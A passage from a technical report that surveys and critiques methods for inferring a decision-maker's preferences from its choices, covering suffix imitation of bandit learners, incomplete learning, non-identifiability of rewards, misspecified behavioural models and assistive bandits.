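How the observer uses the choices also matters. One natural policy is to always bet on the middle of the remaining directions, which is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains them. Besbes and colleagues prove that this gives the best general guarantee for a single decision, but they also show that an observer who repeats it can lose a fixed amount in every round.

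We can picture the problem with three features. Take a circular cone whose sides are 45 degrees from its axis, cut it in half along the axis, and suppose the remaining directions fill one half. The narrowest circular cone around that half is still the original cone, so the observer's estimate is the original axis, which lies on the flat face. Suppose the true weights lie on the curved side, as far as possible from the flat face. An adversary can then offer two options that almost tie under the observer's estimate but differ by about 0.7 under the true weights, and the observer picks the wrong one.

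The learner's choice then removes only a thin layer from the flat face. The new middle lies on the new flat face, and the adversary can repeat this. If the layers are thin enough, the observer loses about 0.7 in every round and learns almost nothing.

Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the remaining directions in a smoother cone whose axis lies well inside them. A large mistake then always rules out a substantial part of the cone. The failure also occurs only if an adversary picks each choice set with the observer's estimate in mind. No such adversary decides when patients join a waiting list, so an observer reading an ordinary record is unlikely to get stuck.

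### When the learner makes mistakes

A more common difficulty is that the learner does not always make the best choice. It can most easily go wrong on the near-ties that locate the boundary, because a mistake there reduces its reward very little. In the plane example, the second choice had a gap of only 0.09. If the learner had picked the other option, the observer would have kept the directions from −140 to 25 degrees and excluded the true one, which is 87.5 degrees from the middle of that range.

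An observer who moves an estimate in small steps, instead of ruling out weights for good, can recover from such errors. Write D_T for the total reward that the learner itself has lost by round T. Sakaue and colleagues prove that the observer's regret is at most of order

d log T + √(D_T · d log T).

They measure this regret against the learner's actual choices. No useful bound against the best options is possible in general, because the observer can't learn anything from a learner who always does nothing. An observer who wants the loss against the best options must add D_T.

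In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, Sakaue (2026) removes the dependence on T and gets a bound of order √d + d^(1/4) · √D_T. If the learner loses 0.01 per round, D_T grows from 100 to 10,000 between ten thousand and a million rounds, but the part of the bound that depends on D_T grows only tenfold. The observer's average loss relative to the learner therefore tends to zero, even though the learner never stops making mistakes. The same bound covers a learner that is still improving. If the weights are known to be non-negative and to add up to 1, the bound is of order log(d+1) + √(D_T · log(d+1)).

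The learner's choices can be far from optimal. Cai and colleagues require only that each choice is at least as good as the observer's recommendation under the true weights. A mediocre doctor can therefore teach a worse one, but the student is then guaranteed only to do about as well as the teacher.

In the song example, an observer can sometimes detect the learner's mistakes. If the learner picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, at least one of those choices must be wrong. Oki and Sakaue have the observer start again whenever such a loop appears. If the learner makes C wrong choices, the observer's regret is at most of order (C + 1) · d log d, even if the observer doesn't know C in advance.

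### Features, fixed weights and variety

A missing feature can mislead the observer even when every choice is optimal. Suppose two lists seem to the observer to contain the same two transplant patients. The learner picks the better-matched patient from the first list and the more urgent one from the second, because the better-matched patient on the second list is too far from the hospital. The observer has no record of distance. Without it, both choices can be optimal under the same weights only if the patients tie, so the observer concludes that urgency counts exactly 2.5 times as much as match, although the true figure is still 2.

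The weighted-sum assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. Besbes and colleagues allow the features to be any suitably smooth functions of an option, such as the square of a patient's age or the product of age and urgency, as long as the observer knows which functions to include.

The weights also have to stay fixed. In the transplant registry, the weights on INR and creatinine rose over the years. A choice from 2000 could rule out the weights that were correct in 2010, and an observer who combined both years might find that no weights fit.

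The last requirement is variety in the choice sets. The regret bounds hold without it, but only because they count losses on the choice sets that appear. In the earlier case, patients' ages always rose in proportion to their urgency. If those are the only two features, all the difference vectors lie along one line, so every choice makes the same cut and a 180-degree range of directions remains however long the record is.

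## Imitating only the late part of a learner's record

An observer who mistakes a learner's early exploration for considered choices will draw wrong conclusions about what the learner wants. To avoid this, Kong and colleagues propose discarding the early rounds and imitating only the rest of the record, the suffix. They call this method Two-Phase Suffix Imitation.

### Discarding the start and fitting the rest

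The setting is the contextual bandit from the transplant example, with N rounds, K options in each round and d features for each option. The rewards are noisy, and the weight vector and each option's feature vector have length at most 1. The choice sets are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the observer must later choose from new sets drawn from the same distribution.

The observer discards the first T rounds, called the *burn-in*, and keeps the other L = N − T. Each list of weights defines a rule that picks the option with the highest weighted sum. The observer adopts the weights whose rule differs from the learner's choice in the fewest kept rounds. Statisticians call this *empirical risk minimisation*.

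Suppose the observer has kept 1,000 waiting lists. A rule that gives urgency twice the weight of match disagrees with the learner on 40 of them, and a rule that gives it three times the weight disagrees on 65, so the observer prefers the first rule. Some of the 40 disagreements may be the learner's mistakes, and others may occur because the rule's weights are slightly wrong, but the observer doesn't have to know which are which.

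An observer can also use the whole history of a learner that improves, and two of the three authors had earlier worked on a method that does this. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) study a learner that updates its policy in batches. They express how its behaviour changes as a quadratic programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. In their experiments, this method beat several imitation methods designed for experienced experts and worked well on records left by novices. But it requires a model of how the learner learns, whereas suffix imitation assumes only that the learner eventually chooses well.

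### From disagreements to mistakes

The observer wants to agree with the best option, but can only count disagreements with the learner. Kong and colleagues connect the two by assuming that, after a burn-in of T rounds, the learner's chance of picking the wrong option is at most η(T) on *every* choice set, where η(T) is below one half and never rises as T grows. The condition comes from Massart and Nédélec (2006). *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* studies classification with two labels and requires the probability of each label to stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

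To see why one half matters, take a choice set where option a is best but the observer's rule picks b. The learner picks a with probability at least 1 − η and b with probability at most η. On this choice set, the observer's rule therefore disagrees with the learner more often than the optimal rule does, by at least 1 − 2η. Where the observer's rule picks the best option, the two rules are the same. Averaging over all choice sets gives

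(disagreement of the observer's rule) − (disagreement of the optimal rule) ≥ (1 − 2η) × (share of choice sets on which the observer's rule is wrong).

If η is 0.2 and the observer's rule disagrees with the learner on 18% of choice sets, while the optimal rule would disagree on 15%, then the observer's rule is wrong on at most (18% − 15%) / 0.6 = 5% of choice sets.

The observer doesn't know the 15%. But the optimal rule was one of the candidates, so the adopted rule has no more disagreements on the kept rounds than the optimal rule has. It can do worse on new choice sets only because the kept rounds were an unlucky sample, and the effect of bad luck shrinks like 1/√L. A wrong pick costs at most 2, since expected rewards lie between −1 and 1. Putting these together, Kong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

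predictive regret ≤ constant / (1 − 2η(T)) × √( (d · log K · log L + log(1/δ)) / L ).

The product d · log K reflects how many different rules the observer had to choose between.

This works even if the learner never stops making mistakes. If it errs 20% of the time on every choice set forever, the observer's predictive regret still tends to zero, because correct choices outnumber mistakes on each set.

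### How much to discard

A longer burn-in leaves better choices but fewer of them. Suppose the record has 10,000 rounds and the learner's error after T rounds is at most 10/√T. The last column compares the resulting bound with the lowest bound any burn-in achieves, ignoring log L, which changes slowly.

| Burn-in T | Learner's error at most | Rounds left | Bound, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
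| 500 | 45% | 9,500 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 32% | 9,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 22% | 8,000 | 1.08 |
| 3,420 | 17% | 6,580 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 14% | 5,000 | 1.05 |
| 8,000 | 11% | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 9,500 | 10% | 500 | 3.0 |

The bound hardly changes for burn-ins between 2,000 and 5,000 rounds. This helps the observer, who doesn't know how fast the learner is improving and so can't calculate the best burn-in. In this example, the best burn-in for a record of N rounds is (20N)^(2/3), which is 34% of a record of 10,000 rounds but 7% of a record of a million.

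Kong and colleagues' corollary uses a burn-in of N^α rounds, where α can be any number between 0 and 1, and they don't try to find the best length. The corollary assumes that the learner's expected regret after T rounds is at most C√T, for some constant C, and that on every choice set the best option beats all the others by at least a fixed amount Δ. Each mistake then adds at least Δ to the regret, so the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most C√T/Δ, or C/(Δ√T) per round. Because Kong and colleagues assume that the error rate never rises, they take this per-round bound as an upper limit on η(T).

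As N grows, the burn-in grows too, and η(T) tends to zero. The discarded share of the record, N^α/N, also tends to zero. The observer's predictive regret is then at most of order √(d · log K / N), up to logarithmic factors.

This holds only for sufficiently large N, and the N required can be very large. If C is 10 and Δ is 0.1, the limit on the error rate is 100/√T, which drops below one half only after a burn-in of 40,000 rounds. The whole record must then have about 130,000 rounds if α = 0.9, and 1.6 billion if α = 0.5. The usual regret bounds for linear learners also grow in proportion to d. If C is 50 because there are 50 features, the burn-in must exceed a million rounds.

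### The experiments

Kong and colleagues tested the method on simulated records of 10,000 rounds, with 50 features and 200 options per round. They drew the features from a normal distribution and scaled them to a length of at most 1, picked the true weights at random, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reward.

The two kinds of learner were LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, and linear Thompson sampling. Linear Thompson sampling draws a random set of weights from its current beliefs and picks the best option under those weights. As its beliefs become more certain, the draws vary less and its choices settle.

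Each record went to three observers. The first kept every round. The second discarded the first N^0.9 rounds, or 3,981 out of 10,000. The third tried a range of burn-in lengths and kept whichever gave the smallest error. A real observer could not do this, because measuring the error requires the true weights.

When Kong and colleagues varied the burn-in, both the predictive regret and the error in the direction of the weights followed a U-shaped curve, and were high when they kept all the data or discarded nearly all of it. They found the same pattern with 20 features and with 50 or 100 options.

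They also compared the observers' estimates of the weights with the learner's own. The observer that kept everything did consistently worse than the learner. The one that discarded N^0.9 rounds was erratic on short records, but on longer ones it clearly beat the first observer and approached the third. Only the third matched the learner. (A figure caption says it outperformed the learner, but the main text describes their errors as similar.) The experiments therefore show that some length of burn-in would have let the observer match the learner, and that N^0.9 was a reasonable guess at that length.

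The observers in the experiments fitted a Boltzmann policy to the learner's choices by softmax regression, instead of minimising disagreements, which is computationally hard. Kong and colleagues justify this by citing a result that a good enough softmax fit also has few disagreements. But that result applies to fits that score close to the best possible among all scoring rules, and the best *linear* rule may fall well short of that score.

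Replacing the count of disagreements with a softmax penalty could explain part of the damage done by early rounds. The count gives a terrible choice the same weight as a slightly inferior one. The softmax penalty grows with how bad the chosen option looks, so a few early experiments with very bad options can shift the estimate a lot.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, also suggests why an observer who doesn't see the rewards can do about as well as the learner. When features point evenly in all directions, as they do in this simulation, the softmax fit points roughly along the average of the directions the learner followed in the kept rounds. The learner used the rewards to form its beliefs about the weights, and if its late beliefs are accurate, so is their average. Averaging also cancels much of the randomness in a Thompson sampler's draws.

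### Errors on average and errors in every context

The corollary's proof is flawed because a regret bound limits how often the learner errs on average over all choice sets, while η(T) has to limit its error on each one.

Suppose one waiting list in a thousand includes a child, and the learner always chooses wrongly on these lists, losing 0.1 each time, but makes no other mistakes. Its expected regret after T rounds is 0.0001T. This stays below 10√T until T reaches 10 billion, so the learner satisfies the corollary's regret condition until then. The corollary implies that its error is below one half on every choice set after 40,000 rounds, but its error on lists with a child is still 100%.

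Errors can also cluster in time. A learner might pick an option at random in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, to keep its information up to date. It does this only about √T times in T rounds, which is compatible with regret of order √T. But with 200 options, it is almost certain to choose wrongly in each of those rounds, however late. Kong and colleagues rule this out by assuming the error rate never rises. Low regret doesn't guarantee this, and an observer can't verify it without knowing the best options, although the paper checks that the learner's choices become more predictable.

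The corollary also assumes a minimum gap between the best option and the runner-up. This assumption does not hold in the paper's experiments, because with normally distributed features two options can be arbitrarily close to tied. By a rough calculation for 50 features and 200 options, all scaled to length 1, the gap averages a little under 0.05 and is below 0.001 in about 2% of rounds.

Near-ties also violate the assumption behind the main theorem. If two options are close enough, LinUCB chooses between them by its optimism about uncertain options, and it can favour the worse one because it knows less about it. Some choice sets will therefore have an error rate of one half or more even after a long burn-in. The factor 1/(1 − 2η) is then not finite and positive, so the theorem gives no bound. Neither the theorem nor the corollary explains why suffix imitation works, though the experiments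 may well show that it does.

### Does the observer match the learner?

Kong and colleagues find it striking that the observer's predictive regret falls at the same rate as the learner's average regret, about 1/√N, even though only the learner sees rewards. However, 1/√N is the learner's worst-case rate, and the corollary assumes a minimum gap that excludes the worst case.

The same kind of learner does much better when there is a minimum gap. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) proved in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* that the total regret of an optimistic linear learner with a fixed set of options then grows only about as fast as (log T)². Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits*, proved similar bounds for choice sets that vary at random, and for Thompson sampling as well as optimistic learners. Ignoring constants,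 the learner's average regret after 100 million rounds is about 0.000003, compared with 0.0001 for a rate of 1/√N. Under these assumptions, the corollary's bound for the observer is much weaker than the learner's own bound.

The observer's bound is probably too pessimistic as well. Massart and Nédélec explain that if the probability of a correct label can be close to one half, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/√n with n examples. If that probability is always above one half by a fixed margin, the error falls almost like 1/n. For a class of rules with complexity 50 and labels that are right 80% of the time, going from 10,000 examples to a million reduces their bound more than fiftyfold, while a 1/√n bound falls only tenfold. Kong and colleagues make the same assumption about the learner's errors but use it only to convert disagreements into mistakes, so they get the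 slower rate. The faster rate doesn't carry over automatically, because Massart and Nédélec assume two labels and independent examples, whereas a learner has many options and its choices depend on its past.

### Decisions and utilities

The corollary also gives little support to the paper's closing claim that the utility function is "entirely recoverable", because the corollary's minimum gap rules out the near-ties that would reveal the exact direction of the weights.

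In the experiments, the estimated direction does approach the true one, but the normally distributed features produce many near-ties, a setting the corollary excludes. Where the corollary applies, the choices leave the direction uncertain.

Neither recovers the length of the weights. The experiments' error measure scales both lists of weights to length 1 before comparing them, so an observer who thought every gap was ten times its true size would get a perfect score.

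### A proof that needs no burn-in

A simpler argument still establishes the corollary's conclusion. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose the observer keeps the whole record, and the learner failed to pick the best option in a share m of the rounds. The optimal rule disagrees with the learner in exactly those rounds. The fitted rule has the fewest disagreements with the learner of any linear rule, so it also disagrees in at most a share m of the rounds. Whenever the fitted and optimal rules differ, at least one of them differs from the learner, so they differ in at most a share 2m of the rounds. If the learner made 300 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the fitted rule picks the wrong option on at most 600 of the recorded choice sets.

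On new choice sets, the observer must allow for sampling error as well:

share of wrong decisions ≤ 2m + constant × √( d · log(KN) / N ),

with high probability. This step compares the fitted rule with the optimal rule, and depends on the learner only through m. The choice sets are independent draws, so it doesn't matter that the learner's choices depend on its past.

If there is a minimum gap Δ, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most its expected regret divided by Δ. Petriconi and colleagues use the same step to show that the share of exploratory rounds in a no-regret learner's record tends to zero. With regret of at most C√N, the average value of m is at most C/(Δ√N), so both terms in the bound fall like 1/√N, apart from logarithms. Each wrong decision has regret of at most 2, so the predictive regret falls at the same rate. This result uses the learner's whole record and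 holds even if the learner's errors cluster on rare choice sets or in particular rounds.

This bound is also useful only for long records. With C = 10 and Δ = 0.1, its first term is 200/√N, which falls below 100% only after 40,000 rounds and is still 20% after a million.

A burn-in can still improve the constants. Suppose the learner's mistakes accumulate in proportion to √t. The second half of the record then contains 29% of them, so discarding the first half reduces the share of rounds that are mistakes by 41%. It also increases the sampling error by 41%, because only half the rounds are left. Discarding more than half helps little further, since the share of mistakes can't fall below half its original value.

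Burn-in can help more when a learner makes most of its mistakes early. If the number of mistakes grows like log N, discarding the first half removes the logarithm from the first term. If a learner chooses at random for the first N^(2/3) rounds and then almost always chooses well, discarding the random rounds improves the rate, but the corollary doesn't cover this learner because its regret grows faster than √N.

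### When the learner never stops making mistakes

The factor of two in this argument is unavoidable without a further assumption. Suppose two rules, one of them optimal, differ on 20% of choice sets. The learner follows both rules where they agree, and picks each rule's choice half the time where they differ. The learner is then wrong in 10% of rounds, and each rule disagrees with it in 10% of rounds. The observer has no reason to prefer either rule, and if it picks the suboptimal one, it will be wrong on 20% of choice sets, twice the learner's error rate.

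Kong and colleagues' assumption excludes this case. If the learner chose correctly 60% of the time on those choice sets, the optimal rule would eventually have fewer disagreements, and the observer would find it. Their theorem is therefore stronger for a learner that keeps making mistakes but is right more often than wrong on every choice set. When the learner's mistakes die out, 2m tends to zero and the observer doesn't need the assumption.

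### Faster rates and near-ties

With a minimum gap, the observer can in fact do better than 1/√N. Massart and Nédélec recall a finding by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that the sampling error is of order 1/n, apart from logarithms, when the labels contain no errors. A similar bound applies to rules that are wrong only rarely on the record. In the argument above, it gives

share of wrong decisions ≤ 4m + constant × d · log(KN) / N.

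If the learner's regret grows like (log N)², as Hamidi and Bayati proved for choice sets with a minimum gap, then m is of order (log N)²/N. The observer's predictive regret then falls at about the same rate as the learner's average regret, and the minimum gap makes this faster rate possible.

The argument also covers the near-ties in the experiments, but with a slower rate. With normally distributed features, the chance that the gap is below a small value g is at most proportional to g, so even if the learner gets all of these near-ties wrong, they make up only a small share of the record. Each of its other mistakes adds at least g to the regret, so there can be at most regret/g of them. Choosing g to balance the two groups makes m at most of order √(regret/N).

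For a learner with regret of order √N, this is N^(−1/4). Hamidi and Bayati's general theorem covers arbitrarily small gaps, and for features like these it implies regret of order N^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of wrong decisions then falls at least as fast as N^(−1/3). Going from 10,000 rounds to a million would reduce this bound by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for a rate of 1/√N. Many of the remaining errors would be near-ties, where the wrong choice loses almost nothing, so the predictive regret may fall faster, though the argument doesn't prove this.

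## Stable choices that are not optimal

The results on imitating a learner's late choices depend on the learner choosing well by then. If it has settled on the wrong option, a longer record does not help the observer.

This happened to the unlucky casino player, who tried each machine once, then always played the one with the higher average, and so stayed with machine B although A was better.

Suppose an observer knows that the player follows this policy, starts with A, and returns to A if the averages tie. The observer also knows that one machine pays on 60% of plays and the other on 50%, but not which is which. The player chooses A once and then B every time after that. This can happen only if A failed on its first play and B paid on its first, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if A is the better machine and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if B is. An observer who began with even odds should now be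 60% confident that B is better, and seeing more choices of B would not change that figure. An observer who mistook the player for a no-regret learner would become certain that B is better.

### Incomplete learning

The player never discovers the mistake because playing B gives information only about B. Suppose the player believes that A pays on 30% of plays and B on 50%. The belief is right about B, so the results agree with it however often the player plays B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls an option like B a decoy and proves that a learner who always plays the apparently best option can get stuck on one forever, even if it knows that the rewards follow one of several possible patterns. This happens if its first samples of the other options fit the wrong pattern and the average reward it observes from the decoy then stays close to the true average. These two events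 are independent, and each has a positive probability.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that with enough options, a greedy learner does some exploring without being designed to, and can beat standard algorithms. An observer can then expect the learner's final choice to be good, though it may not be the best.

Learners that choose at random can also get stuck. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* analyses a rule that makes a machine more likely to be chosen each time it pays. Suppose A is the better machine, and each payout from B cuts the probability of playing A by a tenth. If that probability starts at 50%, 50 payouts from B in a row reduce it to about 0.3%. It falls so fast that the learner may never play A again. A smaller cut per payout makes this failure less likely, but any fixed fraction leaves some chance of it.

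A crowd can also settle on a choice that isn't the best. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read earlier reviews and each choose what looks best for themselves. No customer has a reason to try a badly reviewed product for the benefit of later customers. Banihashem and colleagues prove that learning can fail for a wide range of such short-sighted behaviour, so a product's lasting popularity is weak evidence that it is the best.

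Economists call this *incomplete learning* and have found that it can happen even to a learner who explores optimally. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who doesn't know how well a product will sell at each of a finite set of prices. The seller may never learn this, even by following the best possible policy.

This happens because the seller values profits today more than profits later. Suppose one price brings in 0.5 coins a week. A second price would bring in either 0.6 coins every week or nothing, and the seller thinks there is a 30% chance that it brings in 0.6. Trying the second price for one week would show which is true. If a coin next week is worth 0.9 coins today, finding a better price is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 coin, while a failed trial costs 0.5. The expected gain from trying is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5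 = 0.35, so the seller should never try the second price.

If the seller's beliefs are accurate, 30% of sellers in this position will charge the wrong price forever. Each earns 0.1 coins a week less than they would at the better price, so they are not no-regret learners, even though they are behaving rationally. Later economists also found incomplete learning in problems with a continuous range of prices, and showed that it can be optimal even for sellers who value experimentation.

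### What tests of stability can detect

Kong and colleagues tested whether the learners in their simulations had settled. They split each record into ten periods, fitted an observer to 80% of the rounds in each period, and measured how often it predicted the learner's choices in the other 20%. Over 20 runs, the rank correlation between time and average accuracy was 0.93, where 1 means that accuracy rose from each period to the next. Average accuracy was 0.104 higher in the last 30% of periods than in the first 30%.

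They also trained an observer on the last 30% of the record and compared its choices with the learner's throughout. The share of rounds in which the two agreed was 0.212 higher late in the record than early on. However, the late rounds included the training rounds, so part of this difference may come from testing the observer on choices it had already seen.

These results show that the learners became more predictable and stable, but they can't show that the learners chose well, because both tests use only the choice sets and the choices. The player stuck on B would get perfect late scores, and so would the transplant learner that always makes the wrong choice when the waiting list includes a child. A good learner could score badly if it often picked at random between tied options. Kong and colleagues present the tests only as checks on one observable consequence of their assumption about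 the learner's errors.

Counting how often the learner tried each option can reveal some failures that these tests miss. The stuck player tried A only once, which is too little to estimate how often it gives a reward. Jung and colleagues proved that a learner that reliably achieves low regret with noisy rewards must keep trying every option, so dropping an option after one try is a warning sign. But even a learner that has explored thoroughly might not choose the option with the highest reward.

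### The same choices with opposite rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both parts.

Suppose a gambler always plays machine B. Here are three explanations:

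- The gambler wants to play B and is good at getting what they want. The reward is 1 for playing B and 0 for anything else.
- The gambler wants to avoid B but always does the opposite of what they want. The reward is −1 for playing B and 0 for anything else.
- The gambler has no preferences and plays B regardless. The reward is always 0.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help tell the explanations apart, because each can be extended to cover whatever the agent does there.

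Watching the agent learn doesn't solve the problem either. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the agent seek low rewards instead of high ones, it makes the same choices from the first round onwards, including exploratory ones.

This matters if someone wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper must choose between two actions without knowing whether their rewards are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and any other strategy does worse in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret.

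### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to decide between the three explanations of the gambler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the policy contains a program for the policy, since running the planner on the rewards gives the agent's choices. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations are almost as simple as the policy, because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions.

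A realistic explanation of a person needs more detail, including how strong their biases are. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but have not proved, that this detail makes the realistic explanation more complex than the three simple ones. They do prove that reversing the signs in both the planner and the rewards adds almost no complexity. So even if an observer found the right explanation, a preference for simplicity would give almost no reason to choose it over its opposite.

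These results depend on the programming language. In an artificial language, a single symbol could stand for the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proofs to languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. They also find that measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem.

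### Extra assumptions and evidence

People often agree about what others want, so they must be using assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The guarantee for copying a no-regret learner relies on the normative assumption that the learner has low regret under the true rewards, which rules out an agent that seeks its worst option.

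Researchers have also modelled specific errors, such as discounting the future too steeply, holding false beliefs, or planning only a few steps ahead. With such a model, an observer can explain a bad choice without concluding that the person wanted the bad outcome. This helps only if the model is roughly right, and the observer can't confirm that from the choices alone.

Seeing a few of the agent's rewards can help more directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the rewards are known. The system doesn't need a model of how the agent plans. Given enough data and standard assumptions, its predictions become as good as any that could be made from the behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it could infer rewards even from very poor demonstrations.

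The new behaviour must come from the same kind of agent as the training examples. A system trained on careful learners would misread the player who stopped exploring after one try of each machine. If it were trained on records of such players instead, it could learn that an unbroken run of B's justifies only 60% confidence that B is the better machine, but not which machine this particular player should have chosen.

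Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to confirm that the program's variables mean what their names suggest.

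### The cost of a wrong model

In practice, observers choose a *behavioural model*, a rule that connects rewards to choices, and hope it is close enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes errors in this model from errors in the statistical method used to fit it. A more flexible method can reduce the fitting errors, but if the behavioural model is wrong, even a perfect fit may give rewards that differ from the agent's own.

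Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors different behavioural models are robust to. Suppose an observer assumes a Boltzmann policy, and the agent takes every action at least occasionally. The observer is guaranteed to infer the right optimal actions only if the agent takes those actions most often. The player stuck on B doesn't meet this condition. If they played B 999 times in 1,000, an observer who assumed a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 would conclude that B's reward was higher than A's by ln 999 ≈ 6.9, when A's is actually higher by 0.1.

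If the observer also wants to rank all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong about β but nothing else. An error in β is fairly harmless because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. The paper also proves that if rewards close to the true ones explain the agent's behaviour, the inferred rewards work about as well in a new environment as the agent's behaviour allows. This result doesn't help with the stuck player, whose choices fit rewards that rank the machines in the wrong order.

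Assuming the agent is perfectly optimal is riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no errors. They also show that a small mistake about how much an agent discounts the future can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. The discounting result doesn't apply to bandits, where actions don't affect later situations.

Small errors in the observed choice probabilities can also lead an observer to infer the opposite preferences. With β = 1, an agent with rewards of (0.001, 0) chooses the first action 50.025% of the time, and an agent with rewards of (0, 0.001) chooses it 49.975% of the time, so an observer could easily confuse the two. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their general proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be rare in practice.

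Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They show that if the probabilities of actions change with the rewards in a suitably regular way, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They also prove that without this condition, when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. But their example requires a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

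The two papers also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters, so (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) would count as almost the same. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it makes them opposites.

Hong and colleagues stopped some agents' training early in a game about landing a spacecraft, then inferred where each agent was trying to land by treating it as nearly optimal. Small departures from optimal behaviour caused only small errors in the inferred location. They found a similar pattern using data from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. These results are encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. An agent that has had too little practice at reaching its goal also differs from one that has settled on the wrong goal.

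*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong kind of bias harms reward inference much more than people's biases themselves do. In one example, a person plans only four steps ahead, so they go to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was considering. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in extreme cases, this mistake can lead the observer towards the opposite of the true rewards. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of everything they like better. An observer who thinks everything was in stock will conclude that peanuts are the shopper's favourite.

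### Observers who can try things themselves

An observer who can also choose options and see the rewards doesn't have to trust the learner completely. In *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits*, Lupu, Durand and Precup (2018) adapt the UCB algorithm for such an observer. Their version, Target-UCB, is optimistic only about options that the learner has played more often than the observer has.

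In one experiment, the better of two options gave a reward on 90% of plays and the other on 80%. The watched agent chose the better option with a fixed probability. Even when this probability was only 0.1%, an observer using Target-UCB found the better option, while one who always copied the agent's most common choice kept choosing the worse one. Lupu and colleagues prove that the regret of Target-UCB grows only like log T as long as the watched agent keeps choosing the best option often enough.

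The player stuck on B doesn't meet this condition. Suppose an observer using Target-UCB starts after the player has settled and tries both machines once. Since the player has also tried A only once, Target-UCB is not optimistic about A. If A pays nothing on the observer's first try, which has probability 0.4, the observer never returns to it. Ordinary UCB would eventually try A again. Lupu and colleagues leave open how an observer could detect that it is following a bad guide.

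### Helping someone who is still learning

A helper that never sees the rewards can still correct a learner's mistake if it can influence what the learner tries. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who suggests an option in each round and a robot that decides which option to play. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the person's suggestions.

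Suppose the person keeps suggesting machine B. The robot usually plays B but occasionally plays A. The person sees how often A pays, and their average for A approaches 0.6. They then start suggesting A. The robot keeps trying every machine, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret tends to zero if the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other, even if the person doesn't explore.

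If a robot doesn't account for the fact that the person is still learning, and always plays the person's most frequent suggestion, both can get stuck on the wrong machine.

A person who learns badly alone can be easy for a robot to help. With the two casino machines, someone who stays with a machine after it pays and switches after it doesn't will play A only about 56% of the time, however long they continue. But a robot that knows this rule can infer from each suggestion whether the last play paid, so it can use the best available bandit algorithm. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, the average regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone.

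The robot's model of the person strongly affects how much it helps. Chan and colleagues simulated a person who usually chose the option with the best average and sometimes chose at random. A robot trained to help this learner raised the total reward by 2.13 over 50 rounds. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option, and only occasionally made mistakes, reduced it by 3.95. The first robot also helped the three other suboptimal learners they tested, though in most cases by less than a robot trained for that learner. All the people were simulated, so the results don't show which model would work best for real ones.

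## What the exploration phase reveals and converged behaviour hides

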